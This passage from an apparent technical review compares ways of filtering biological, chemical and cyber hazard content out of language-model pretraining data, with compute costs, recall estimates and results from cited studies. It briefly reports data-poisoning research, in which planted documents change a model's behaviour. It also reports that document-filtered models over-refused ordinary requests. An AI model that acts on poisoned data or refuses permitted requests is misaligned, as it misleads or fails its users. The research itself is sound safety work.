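which matches the table. The same calculation for the annealing text comes within about 1% of the published figure. So they probably charged the scan for half a training step, when a forward pass costs closer to a quarter of one. If flagged documents really are longer than average, the two errors partly cancel. Neither matters much for the total, because the two scans together come to only a quarter of one percent of training.

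The table has no separate row for extracting the blocklist's terms with Llama, which would have taken about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs by the earlier estimate. The labelling row may include that compute. The table also omits the trials with BERT and SciBERT.

### Scanning without the blocklist

If ModernBERT-large had read all 500 billion pretraining tokens, the scan would have taken

2 × 395 × 10⁶ × 5 × 10¹¹ ≈ 4.0 × 10²⁰ FLOPs,

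or about 1.3% of training. This is lower than the 1.9% that an earlier section gives for a similar classifier, mainly because the measured cost of training, at 8.32 FLOPs per parameter per token, was higher than the usual 6.

At the speed of the training run, the full scan would take about 197 GPU-hours, compared with 34 for the scan of flagged documents in the table. By this count, the blocklist saved about 160 GPU-hours, or $320 at $2 an hour, which is very little in return for a permanent limit on recall. The smaller ModernBERT would reduce the full scan to 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or about 0.5% of training compute, though it might be less accurate.

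However, switching off the blocklist without retraining the classifier could remove many more harmless documents. The classifier would also have to scan the other 91.58% of the corpus, about 375 million documents, and wrongly flagging 1% of them would remove another 3.75 million. It might wrongly flag more than 1%, because the threshold is as low as 0.0105 and the classifier has seen so few ordinary pages. A group that wanted a single-stage scan should add randomly chosen web pages to the training set and then choose a new threshold.

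### A day and a half on 80 GPUs

The case against the blocklist depends on the scan running about as efficiently as training. O'Brien and colleagues mention in a footnote that their end-to-end filtering run took about 1.5 days on a cluster of 80 H100s:

1.5 × 24 × 80 = 2,880 GPU-hours.

Training one model took 15,632 GPU-hours, so by this measure filtering took up to 18% as much as training, not 0.83%. The 18% is an upper limit because some of the 80 GPUs may have been idle or free for other jobs part of the time. The table compares ways of counting the same work, and "training speed" in it is again 558 trillion FLOPs per second.

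| Basis | GPU-hours | Share of one training run |
|---|---|---|
| Scans only, at training speed | 38 | 0.2% |
| All filtering FLOPs, at training speed | 130 | 0.8% |
| Elapsed time on 80 H100s | 2,880 | 18% |

The gap is a factor of 22 if the footnote covers preparation, and about 75 if it covers only the scans. In the second case, each GPU averaged

7.7 × 10¹⁹ / (2,880 × 3,600) ≈ 7.4 trillion FLOPs per second,

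which is less than 1% of its peak. Essential AI's scan, itself far from efficient, managed ten times that.

Other projects' scans also suggest that 2,880 GPU-hours is high. At the speed Essential AI measured for a classification head, its slightly larger model could process all 550 billion tokens in about 770 GPU-hours. The two-stage run used nearly four times as many GPU-hours, even though its classifier processed less than a tenth of the documents.

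### Where the time may have gone

O'Brien and colleagues left the FLOP table and the footnote unchanged in the version they published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Their project summary gives only the FLOP figure, and the lead researcher's later remarks on filtering in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (O'Brien, 2026) are about how well it resists attackers, not how long it takes. The explanations below are therefore inferences from the published settings.

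**Full-precision arithmetic.** Developers usually train and run language models with 16-bit numbers, but O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT with 32-bit ones. They may have scanned with 32-bit numbers too, since the model stays in that format unless someone converts it. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic as 67 trillion FLOPs per second, compared with the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion used in the estimates so far. At the same utilisation, the scans would take 15 times as long, or about 570 GPU-hours. The chip also has a faster mode that rounds 32-bit numbers before multiplying them. Its peak is half the 16-bit peak, so the scans would take only twice as long as with 16-bit numbers.

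A GPU processes documents in batches, and simple software pads the shorter ones with blank tokens until all are the same length. The pretraining documents average about 1,220 tokens, so padding each one to the full 8,192 would make the GPU do 8,192 / 1,220 ≈ 6.7 times as much work as necessary. Sorting documents by length before batching them avoids most of this extra work.

In the worst case for both, 32-bit arithmetic and full padding would together slow the scans by a factor of about 100, more than enough to explain the gap. The real slowdown was probably smaller.

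**CPU work on GPU machines.** If O'Brien and colleagues ran the blocklist on the same cluster, the GPUs would have stood idle in the meantime but still counted towards the 2,880 hours. How long this took depends on the software. The 550 billion tokens fill about 2.2 terabytes, which the Aho–Corasick algorithm can search in a few CPU-hours. A program that searched separately for each of the 6,178 terms, at an assumed 200 million bytes per second, would need

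2.2 × 10¹² × 6,178 / (200 × 10⁶ × 3,600) ≈ 19,000 CPU-hours.

If the cluster had 1,000 CPU cores (also an assumption), that is 19 hours, or about half of the day and a half.

Moving 2.2 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about half an hour, so the network alone can't explain much. Slow storage, or millions of small reads and writes, could have kept the GPUs waiting longer.

The word "end-to-end" might also cover the preparatory work done by Llama. Generating text is slow, but Llama didn't have a huge amount to generate. Essential AI's 72-billion-parameter model produced answers of roughly 800 tokens at 0.62 documents per second per GPU. At that speed, 75,000 labels and 90,000 rewritten documents would take about 74 GPU-hours. Full-length rewrites would take longer, probably a few hundred GPU-hours.

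Anyone with a GPU could settle much of this by timing each stage on a small sample to see how the hours were divided between them. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* page links to the project's code.

### Which figure to plan with

The two figures lead to opposite conclusions about the blocklist. Judged by FLOPs, it saves a few hundred dollars. But if the classifier took up the whole 2,880 GPU-hours and read only 8.6% of all documents, then reading everything with the same software would have taken

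2,880 / 0.086 ≈ 33,000 GPU-hours,

more than twice as long as training the model. A group with an inefficient classifier needs a blocklist, while a group with an efficient one can choose whether to have one.

Most of the likely causes are avoidable. A group could run the blocklist on CPU machines, save the flagged documents, and rent GPUs only for the second stage. That stage could use 16-bit arithmetic and process documents sorted by length. At the speed of Essential AI's scan, 74 trillion FLOPs per second, the two scans would take about 290 GPU-hours and cost $580, a tenth of the $5,760 for the full 2,880 hours.

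The 18% figure is also based on attributing the whole filtering run to a single model. O'Brien and colleagues released checkpoints from three pretraining runs on filtered text, and dividing the filtering among them brings it to about 6% of each. For a model with ten times as many parameters, trained on the same 550 billion tokens, even the full 2,880 GPU-hours would be under 2% of the training time.

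## Recall: how to measure it and what each extra point costs

An audit of flagged documents measures a filter's precision but not its recall, which depends on the hazardous documents the filter missed. These are scattered among far more harmless ones.

### Searching for 20,000 documents among 949 million

Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, of which 0.1% are hazardous. A filter has 98% recall and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless documents.

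- hazardous documents flagged: 1,000,000 × 0.98 = 980,000
- harmless documents flagged: 999,000,000 × 0.05 ≈ 50 million
- total flagged: about 51 million
- hazardous documents left: 20,000, among 949 million unflagged ones

The filter's precision is 1.9%, so a judge that reads flagged documents at random will find 100 hazardous ones after about 5,200. At 1.4 documents per second, the speed of Essential AI's teacher model, that takes one GPU-hour. Among the unflagged documents, only one in 47,450 is hazardous. Finding 100 of those means judging about 4.7 million documents:

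4.745 × 10⁶ / (1.4 × 3,600) ≈ 940 GPU-hours, or $1,900 at $2 an hour.

The random error of such a count is roughly its square root, so a count of 100 has an error of about 10. The estimate of missed documents would then be accurate to within about 10%, which puts recall between 97.8% and 98.2%. A tenth of the sample, which takes 94 GPU-hours, is enough to distinguish 98% recall from 90%, because it should turn up about 10 hazardous documents at 98% and about 50 at 90%.

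Very small samples are misleading. A developer who judged 10,000 unflagged documents would most likely find no hazardous ones. Finding none in n documents rules out only rates above about 3/n (with 95% confidence), so up to 285,000 hazardous documents could remain, and recall could be as low as 77%.

The judge also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags one harmless document in a thousand as hazardous, the 4.7 million documents will produce about 4,700 false alarms alongside the 100 real finds. Counting all of these as hazardous would put recall near 50%. Specialists therefore have to check every document the judge flags, which takes 160 hours at an assumed two minutes per document and probably costs more than the GPUs. Hazardous documents that the judge passes make recall look better than it is, and this error is harder to correct because specialists never see those documents.

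### Sampling by score

A developer can use the classifier's scores to reduce the number of documents it must review to estimate recall. Most of the hazardous documents the classifier missed probably scored just below the threshold, so the developer can group the unflagged documents by score and sample the highest-scoring group much more heavily. The developer then weights each hazardous document found by the size of its group divided by the number of documents sampled from that group.

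For a given amount of judging, the error is smallest when the sample from each group is proportional to

√(documents in the group × hazardous documents in the group).

The developer has to guess the second number from a small trial. The table assumes that 80% of the missed documents are in the top 1% by score, and 98% in the top 10%.

| Unflagged documents by score | Documents | Missed hazardous documents | Documents to judge |
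|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 9.5 million | 16,000 | 149,000 |
| Next 9% | 85 million | 3,600 | 212,000 |
| Bottom 90% | 854 million | 400 | 223,000 |

The total of 584,000 documents is an eighth of the 4.7 million and gives the same expected error. Judging them takes about 116 GPU-hours, and specialists would check about 840 finds instead of 4,800.

The method is weakest in the bottom group, where the judge will most likely find nothing. By the 3/n rule, that group could still contain as many as 11,500 hazardous documents, so the developer could claim a recall of at least about 97%. The method also fails if the classifier gives low scores to whole kinds of hazardous text, such as documents in a language it never saw in training, because most of the misses are then in the bottom group. Grouping the documents with a second filter that works differently, such as one that counts listed terms,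 gives some protection.

A blocklist produces no scores, and a pipeline that starts with a blocklist never runs its classifier on unflagged text. The developer can still run the classifier on a random sample. Running ModernBERT-large on 10 million documents would take about 5 GPU-hours at training speed, or 36 at the speed of Essential AI's scan, assuming an average of 1,220 tokens per document, as in the corpus that O'Brien and colleagues filtered.

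### Where the blocklist's 98% comes from

O'Brien and colleagues report that their blocklist has a recall of 98%, and infer that the vast majority of hazard-proxy documents are probably filtered out. They measured it on 10,809 hazardous test documents:

- 2,444 papers that experts had selected for WMDP
- 7,338 versions of such papers rewritten by a language model
- 1,027 web pages that Llama had judged hazardous

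The web pages can't include any that the blocklist missed, because Llama only labelled pages the blocklist had already flagged. Adding them to the WMDP documents raised the published recall from 98.02% to 98.21%, but only by adding documents the blocklist was certain to catch. The number of misses was about 194 in both cases (1.98% of 9,782 documents and 1.79% of 10,809).

The other 90% of the test is also easy, because the blocklist's terms came from papers in the same WMDP collection and a full scientific paper has many chances to contain two of them. So 98% is a fair estimate of recall on research papers like those in WMDP, but it is very weak evidence of recall on forum posts, lecture notes or lab manuals on the open web.

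The paper's results don't rule out much lower recall on the web. By the earlier estimate, the blocklist flagged about 3.9 million hazardous documents in the pretraining corpus and left about 375 million documents unflagged.

| Hazardous share of unflagged documents | Missed documents | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 80,000 | 98% |
| 0.1% | 375,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 3.75 million | 51% |

If recall on the web really is 98%, checking it would have taken 93 GPU-hours, compared with up to 2,880 for the filtering run itself. At that recall, one unflagged document in about 4,700 is hazardous, so finding 100 means judging 467,000 documents at 1.4 per second. The search is ten times shorter than in the first example because Llama's broad definition makes hazardous documents more common.

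### Four filtered models compared

Another way to judge a filter is to train a model on the text it lets through and test what the model knows. O'Brien and colleagues did this for every combination of single-stage filtering (the blocklist alone) and two-stage filtering (the blocklist, then ModernBERT) in pretraining and annealing.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP, multiple choice | WMDP, cloze | WMDP average | MMLU | General average |
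|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 39.7% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Single-stage | Single-stage | 35.4% | 24.4% | 29.9% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Single-stage | Two-stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 30.4% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.3% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Two-stage | Single-stage | 36.8% | 25.2% | 31.0% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

Guessing scores 25% on both WMDP tests. The multiple-choice test leaves out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the cloze test, the model rates each answer without seeing the others, so it can't choose by comparing them.

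All four filters cut the average score above chance by 59% to 67% relative to the unfiltered model, and the filtered models scored close to chance on the cloze test. But the differences among the four are too small to rank them. The tests have 868 and 1,076 questions, which gives the average a sampling error of about one point, and the filtered averages span only 1.1 points. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that single-stage filtering broadly gives the lowest WMDP scores, as one would expect from a stricter filter, but these results are weak evidence for that conclusion.

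The general average is also less informative than it looks, because most of its variation comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The models scored between 47% and 54% on it, but LAMBADA scores were unstable in this project. A short round of fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions raised the unfiltered model's score by almost ten points.

MMLU is a better test for damage because it has about 14,000 questions and a sampling error of 0.4 points. Both models with single-stage annealing lost 1.7 points, while the two with two-stage annealing lost 0.1 and 1.0. So removing too much probably does some harm, and the classifier's review helps most on the annealing text, which includes many scientific papers. Part of the loss may be the biology knowledge that the filter was meant to remove, since at least eight of MMLU's 57 subjects are biological or medical.

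These scores don't establish the filter's recall on the web. WMDP's questions come partly from the same papers that supplied the blocklist's terms, so neither the recall test nor the exam would detect other kinds of hazardous knowledge. The unfiltered model was also weak, scoring only 11 points above chance on the cloze test, so a filter with 90% recall might well have pushed it down to chance too.

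### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A filter that catches hazardous documents can still miss hazardous sentences in the documents it passes. Rathi and Radford measured how much this matters for medical text, using two ways of filtering single tokens. With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder.

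They expressed the result as a compute slowdown, meaning how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters:

- removing tokens gave a slowdown of over 7,000
- removing documents gave a slowdown of about 30

When models train on 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size. In medicine, the token-filtered model was therefore about as good as an ordinary model with 1.8 billion / √7,000 ≈ 22 million parameters, and the document-filtered model was about as good as one with 1.8 billion / √30 ≈ 330 million. The smallest model in the main experiments had 61 million parameters and used about 890 times less compute than the largest, so a 7,000-fold slowdown seems to require extending the trend well beyond the measured range. That makes the 22 million estimate shaky, but the gap between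 the two methods is still very large.

Token filtering has the advantage because medical text is spread thinly across the corpus, so document filtering removed a lot of non-medical text and still left plenty of medical text in. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in them were medical. Of all documents, 37% were more than a tenth medical, so at least 19% were above that level and still passed the filter. Weapons knowledge is rarer than medicine and may be concentrated in fewer documents, in which case token filtering would have less of an advantage.

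Document filtering also led to excessive refusals. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else, the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, while the token-filtered models didn't.

Scanning only the last part of the corpus is a poor way to save compute. When Rathi and Radford switched on the token filter 40% of the way through training, it was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start.

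### Label errors and lower thresholds

Rathi and Radford tested how labeling errors affect filtering by randomly flipping some of the labels from their best token classifier and training models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. The classifier's labels already differed from the reference labels on 11% of tokens. A small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, and further increases had progressively smaller effects. Flipping 5% of the labels raises the error rate only from 11% to 15%, but it returns to the training data one in twenty of the medical tokens that the filter had caught.

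Random flips are probably worse than a real classifier's mistakes at the same error rate, because they return the clearest medical passages to the training data as often as the borderline ones, while a real classifier mostly misses borderline ones. But a real classifier can also miss an entire topic or language, which random flips never do.

A developer with a poor classifier can lower the threshold so that the filter removes more text. Rathi and Radford tried a range of thresholds and found that, in large enough models, stricter filters gave a better trade-off between losing medical ability and keeping other abilities. A strict filter removes nearly all of the medical text but a smaller share of everything else, and a large model can learn the other subjects from what is left. But each stricter threshold also made the models worse at non-medical text.

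Token classifiers were also more robust to poor training labels. When the researchers trained a strong classifier on labels from a much weaker one, the token version outperformed its teacher, while the document version did worse than its own.

### The price of each extra point

How much harmless text a lower threshold removes depends on how far apart the classifier's scores for hazardous and harmless documents are. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width. In the example of a billion documents, 98% recall and 5% false alarms mean that the centres of the curves are 3.7 standard deviations apart. Moving the threshold then gives:

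| Recall | Hazardous documents left | Harmless documents removed | Harmless documents removed per extra hazardous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100,000 | 8 million | |
| 95% | 50,000 | 20 million | 240 |
| 98% | 20,000 | 50 million | 1,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 85 million | 3,500 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 271 million | 21,000 |

Raising recall from 98% to 99% removes another 35 million harmless documents, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% removes another 186 million. The last row could easily be too optimistic, because real scores don't follow bell curves and the hardest documents may be harder to catch than those curves imply.

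Replacing the lost text costs very little as long as the group has more text than it needs. At 1,000 tokens per document, a filter with 98% recall removes about 51 billion tokens from the trillion. Replacing them requires scanning about 54 billion more, which costs $43 with a small neural classifier at $800 per trillion tokens. DCLM-baseline has about 3.8 trillion tokens, and O'Brien and colleagues pretrained on 500 billion, so a university group will usually have text to spare.

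A group that has used up its text can train on some of it twice. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this on model performance in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. They trained models of 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens each, varying the amount of distinct text, and scored them on 22 tasks. They also varied weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training and makes a model less prone to memorising its data.

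| Passes over the text | Distinct tokens | Score, usual weight decay | Score, best weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 billion | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 126 billion | 0.541 | 0.546 |
| 5 | 50 billion | 0.532 | 0.539 |
| 10 | 25 billion | 0.489 | 0.523 |

Even discarding half the text and training on the rest twice lowered the score by only 0.004. Training would need 1.05 passes over the remaining text to make up the original length after a filter with 98% recall, and 1.37 passes after one with 99.9% recall. Both are fewer than two passes, so the effect on general ability should be hard to detect.

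The comparison is limited because Fang and colleagues reduced the amount of text without targeting a subject. A hazard filter's false alarms are concentrated in subjects such as virology, and repeating web pages about cooking won't replace the harmless virology text it removed. Repetition also means that the model trains on every missed hazardous document more than once.

### Would large models do better with no filter?

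In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) argue that with enough compute, models do best without any data filtering. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the tokens. Small models learned more from the filtered versions. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better with the unfiltered sample if they trained on it for long enough.

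The researchers then repeated the comparison with larger samples and one of the filters, and extended the trend to a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens. They predict that the unfiltered collection will overtake the filtered one at about 10³⁰ FLOPs, about 2,000 times the compute they cite for the largest current training runs. O'Brien and colleagues trained their model with 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs, about 30 million times less compute than the predicted crossover. Fang and colleagues found an advantage for filtering at that smaller scale. With adjusted weight decay, ten passes over a strictly filtered corpus beat one pass over the ten-times-larger corpus it came from.

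These experiments tested quality filters, not hazard filters. A quality filter discards most of the web in the hope of training a better model, whereas a hazard filter discards a few percent to make a model worse at one thing. The finding that discarded text has some value, and that this value rises with compute, still applies to hazard filters. So a developer with a very large budget has more reason to care about false alarms than a university group.

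### Localising knowledge instead of removing text

If labels are bound to be imperfect, a developer could use a training method that tolerates their errors. *Gradient Routing* (2024) proposed steering hazardous knowledge into a chosen part of the network during training, then deleting that part. A test on a 0.7-billion-parameter model used only 20 virology-related tokens as labels, such as "virus" and "genome". After deletion and some retraining on virology text, prediction error rose by 0.182 on WMDP's hazardous biology papers but by only 0.032 on ordinary educational text.

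Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed an improved version and compared it directly with filtering. It works as follows.

1. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. In the larger experiment this was one of 32 attention heads (the components that compare tokens) and 64 of 4,096 internal units in each layer.
2. Text with the label "hazardous" changes only the reserved part.
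3. Text with the label "harmless" passes through the network with the reserved part switched off.
4. Unlabelled text trains the whole network as usual.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

The method tolerates missed documents because the reserved part of the model soon specialises in the unwanted subject. When the model later trains on unlabelled text about that subject, most of the learning happens in the reserved part. With filtering, the model learns in full from every document the filter misses.

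Shilov and colleagues measured the difference by trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, which is less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This share fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

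They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using the labels of Wikipedia's own topic classifier. At any given level of general ability, the model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered text. But it was no more resistant to fine-tuning than a model trained with the stricter of two filters. Both needed 92 million tokens of biology text to recover, compared with 85 million for the model trained with the looser filter.

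Localisation uses more compute than filtering. In the Wikipedia experiment, the penalty was 5% to 6% of training compute. For O'Brien and colleagues' training run, that would be 780 to 940 GPU-hours, or up to $1,900, and it would recur with every new model, whereas filter scores can be reused. The penalty was larger in the Spanish experiment, where the finished model's English was only about as good as that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

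The method doesn't remove the need for a scan either, since something still has to label the text, but it can tolerate a less accurate classifier that uses less compute. To argue for the method, Shilov and colleagues cite 44% precision at 98% recall for the "hazardous biology classifier" of O'Brien and colleagues. Those figures are for the blocklist, before the classifier has reviewed anything.

The evidence so far comes from small models and harmless stand-ins for hazardous content. Shilov and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept, and their models were too weak to produce meaningful WMDP scores. For now, filtering is the safer choice for a university group with a decent classifier. Localisation is more attractive to a developer who can't get good labels, or who wants both a full and a restricted version of a model from one training run.

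### Larger models and the documents that slip through

Larger models generally need fewer examples to learn something, so recall that is adequate for a small model may be too low for a large one. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They warn that the trend could reverse, with very capable models learning dangerous abilities from the few samples a filter misses.

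The number of missed documents also grows with the corpus. If 0.1% of 15 billion documents are hazardous, a filter with 98% recall misses 300,000 of them, or about 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used as much text in their longest fine-tuning attack, though here it would be scattered through 15 trillion tokens. Keeping the number of missed documents at 20,000 would require 99.87% recall, and by the bell-curve estimate the filter would then remove about a quarter of the harmless text.

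Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to change a model's behaviour. The number of documents needed stayed roughly constant as models grew, which implies that larger models need more accurate filters. But planting one behaviour is much easier than teaching a body of technical knowledge, so the comparison may exaggerate the danger.

Mohri and colleagues found similar evidence when they added web pages with the words in random order to their training text. A 330-million-parameter model that trained for long enough usually became better at predicting normal text, even though the added pages showed only which words occur together. If models can learn from text this damaged, they may also learn something from the fragments of hazardous documents that a filter leaves behind.

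Neither finding tests the worry directly. A direct test would require training models of increasing size on text filtered at the same known recall. Rathi and Radford call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters, which are larger than most university groups can train.

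## How biology, chemistry and cyber content differ

Scanning takes about the same compute per token for any hazard. The total cost of a filter still varies, because biology, chemistry and cybersecurity differ in how many labelled examples exist and how much useful text resembles the hazardous text.

The table compares the publicly available figures. The biology figures come from O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline. Most of the cyber figures come from *RedSage*, for which Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) collected security text to train an assistant for security staff, not to remove it from training data.

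| | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public labelled documents | 24,453 hazard-proxy papers and 66,360 general biology papers | None known | WMDP's two cyber sets, and 4.6 million texts labelled "cyber" or "not cyber" |
| Share of web documents flagged | 8.42% by a blocklist, 0.94% after review | Unknown | 0.51% by a topic classifier |
| Cost of reading the flagged text with GPT-6 Luna, per trillion tokens | $4,200 | Unknown | $260 |
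| Useful text that looks similar | Medicine, vaccines, gene therapy | Industrial chemistry, safety data | Programming, system administration, defence |

The flagged shares don't show which hazard is more common, because the biology review was meant to find hazardous documents, while the cyber classifier was meant to flag any cyber content, most of which is harmless.

### Biology

Biology filters are easier to start building because experts have already done the labelling. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that its 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity cost over $200,000 to develop. A group building a biology filter can use the papers matched to the biology questions without paying for that work, though it has to apply for access to the papers that serve as proxies for hazardous content.

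The general biology papers are as valuable as the hazardous ones. A classifier trained on hazard-proxy papers and random web pages could score well by recognising any biology. With 2.7 general papers for every hazard-proxy paper, it has to learn to distinguish hazardous biology from ordinary biology. Both sets consist of papers, so the group still needs labelled web pages, but labelling them takes little compute. O'Brien and colleagues' labelling with Llama would take about 22 GPU-hours at training speed.

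A group that reuses the labels also adopts WMDP's definition of the hazard. Li and colleagues focused on agents that could cause a pandemic and included only some material on lethal agents that don't spread between people, such as anthrax. A filter trained on their labeled papers may therefore be worse at detecting content on bacteria and toxins. They also counted research on viral vectors (viruses that carry genes into cells) as hazardous, though they acknowledged its large benefits for gene therapy. A group that disagrees with that classification has to relabel those papers.

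### Chemistry

WMDP includes chemistry questions, but there appears to be no matching set of chemistry documents, and no published pretraining study appears to isolate chemistry. Anthropic's filter covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with a single score, so its results don't show how much of the chemistry it caught. Glarou and Jaggi name chemical misuse as a concern, but their experiments are on medical knowledge.

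Li and colleagues point out that chemistry is difficult to label by topic, because questions within a topic such as synthesis or procurement range from harmless to highly sensitive. A classifier that flags all text about chemical synthesis would be far too broad.

Chemistry suits a blocklist better than biology in one respect, because treaties and export-control lists name specific compounds, and many compounds have registry numbers that are the same in every language. But most pages that name a toxic compound probably do so for harmless reasons. Chemical safety data sheets were among the typical false alarms in the *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* audit described earlier. A list of toxic products would also miss a page that describes a dangerous synthesis but names only ordinary starting materials.

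A group would therefore have to pay chemists to label documents. Labeling 5,000 documents at two minutes each takes about 167 hours, which costs $10,000 at an assumed $60 an hour. Scanning a trillion tokens with a small neural classifier costs $800, so for chemistry, labels could easily cost more than compute.

### Cyber text

Finding text about cybersecurity is easy. Suryanto and colleagues trained their classifier on a public dataset of Reddit posts, StackExchange questions and arXiv papers. The labels came from forum categories, tags and keywords, so no person or language model had to label the documents. After dropping very short texts, the researchers had 4.62 million training examples.

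They fine-tuned the smaller ModernBERT, with 149 million parameters, and applied it to 17.2 trillion tokens of FineWeb. If it read every token, the scan took

2 × 149 × 10⁶ × 17.2 × 10¹² ≈ 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

That is about 2,600 GPU-hours at training speed, or 19,000 at the speed of Essential AI's scan. The classifier flagged about 125 million of 24.5 billion documents. (The paper also gives the share as 0.77%, but its own counts make it 0.51%.)

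On about 2,460 web articles, the classifier had 90.2% recall and 93.8% precision. Its precision may be much lower on the wider web, where nearly every page is unrelated to the topic. Wrongly flagging 0.5% of harmless pages would produce about 122 million flags, almost as many as the classifier raised in total.

These labels mark the subject but don't separate attack from defence, which is the harder problem. Attackers and defenders use the same words because they work on the same flaws. Administrators use a vulnerability warning to decide which software to patch, but attackers can also use it to choose targets. Suryanto and colleagues' collection includes the manual for arp-scan, a program that lists the devices on a local network. An intruder might choose the next machine to break into with the same scan that an administrator runs to find an unauthorised laptop. A filter has to keep the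 manual for both or remove it for both. Li and colleagues warn that removing such knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers.

Even WMDP's cyber questions include ordinary computing. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a human review of 128 of them, which judged 20 harmless, including one about the command for changing a file's permissions. The paper calculates that a model that starts at 58% and loses only its dangerous knowledge should end up at about

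(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 30%,

where guessing would give 25%. A score below that may mean the model has lost some basic computing as well. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), which used the cyber documents released with WMDP, suppressed this knowledge in a 7-billion-parameter model and lowered its score from 43.1% to 26.5%. The same calculation puts that model's floor at about 28%. The gap is small enough to be noise, but it is a reason to test basic computing separately.

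It may be easier to separate working attack code from explanations than to separate attack from defence. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) separates chatbot requests for working attack code from requests for explanations. For one large source of mostly general security questions, a deliberately broad pattern filter first selects requests phrased as orders to write code. Five language models from four vendors then classify the 3,133 candidates from all sources. Running five models at GPT-6 Luna's price over the flagged cyber text would cost about $1,300 per trillion tokens of corpus. The method may work less well on web pages, because a single page can contain an explanation, a defence and a working exploit, whereas a chatbot request is usually for one thing.

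The token filtering that Rathi and Radford tested might suit pages such as security tutorials, because it could remove the exploit and keep the rest. It would work less well inside a program, where deleting a few lines leaves broken code for the model to learn from.

### Code repositories

Suryanto and colleagues trained their classifier on forum posts and papers, so its accuracy on source code is unknown. A program's purpose depends on what it does when it runs, and the clearest evidence of that purpose is often in the repository's description or README. A filter that scores files one at a time could remove the README and keep the attack code. Scoring the whole repository with a classifier trained on labelled code would work better.

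Purpose is also ambiguous in code. Security teams write small programs that trigger a flaw to check that a patch works, and attackers can run the same programs on unpatched machines.

False alarms matter a lot in cyber filtering because programming is one of the main uses of language models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) trained its 800-million-parameter models on a mix in which about 15% of the tokens are code. At that share, a trillion-token corpus has 150 billion tokens of code, and wrongly flagging 1% of that code removes 1.5 billion tokens. The losses would probably fall most heavily on code that manages memory, handles network traffic or runs an operating system, since attack code does the same things.

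Roland and colleagues ran what appears to be the only public pretraining experiment that includes cyber filtering. They trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, some of them without arXiv papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems. The larger the model, the further filtering set it back on the removed subjects, while its performance on the remaining text stayed close to that of an unfiltered model. (The researchers trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes.)

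The experiment provides little evidence about hacking ability, though. Roland and colleagues left ordinary code in the corpus and did not filter web pages or exploit programs. They measured only how well the models predicted text and gave them no programming tasks. They also took the labels from each document's source, so classifier errors did not affect the filtering.

One experiment tested the effect of missing labels on a model with 400 million parameters. When half the training text had no labels and the filter let all the unlabelled text through, the model was as good at the removed subjects as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. That figure is an average over cybersecurity, virology, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With complete labels, the filtered model was slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, probably because the specialised text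 also helps a model with other subjects.

There is no public evidence on whether removing attack code from a corpus makes a model worse at programming, and developers' reports may not provide any soon. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filtering for adult content and personal data, and lists detection of individual harms as future work.

Filtering may also work less well for cyber than for biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works best for precise knowledge found in a small subset of documents. Details of a particular exploit fit that description, but skill at finding new flaws doesn't, because much of it comes from reading code well, which a model can learn from any code. Multiple-choice questions would mostly fail to measure this skill. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) pairs question sets with forty capture-the-flag challenges,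 in which the model has to break into a practice system or analyse a file to find a hidden string. A group that filters cyber text needs practical tests like these, along with ordinary programming tests.

### Lost usefulness for science

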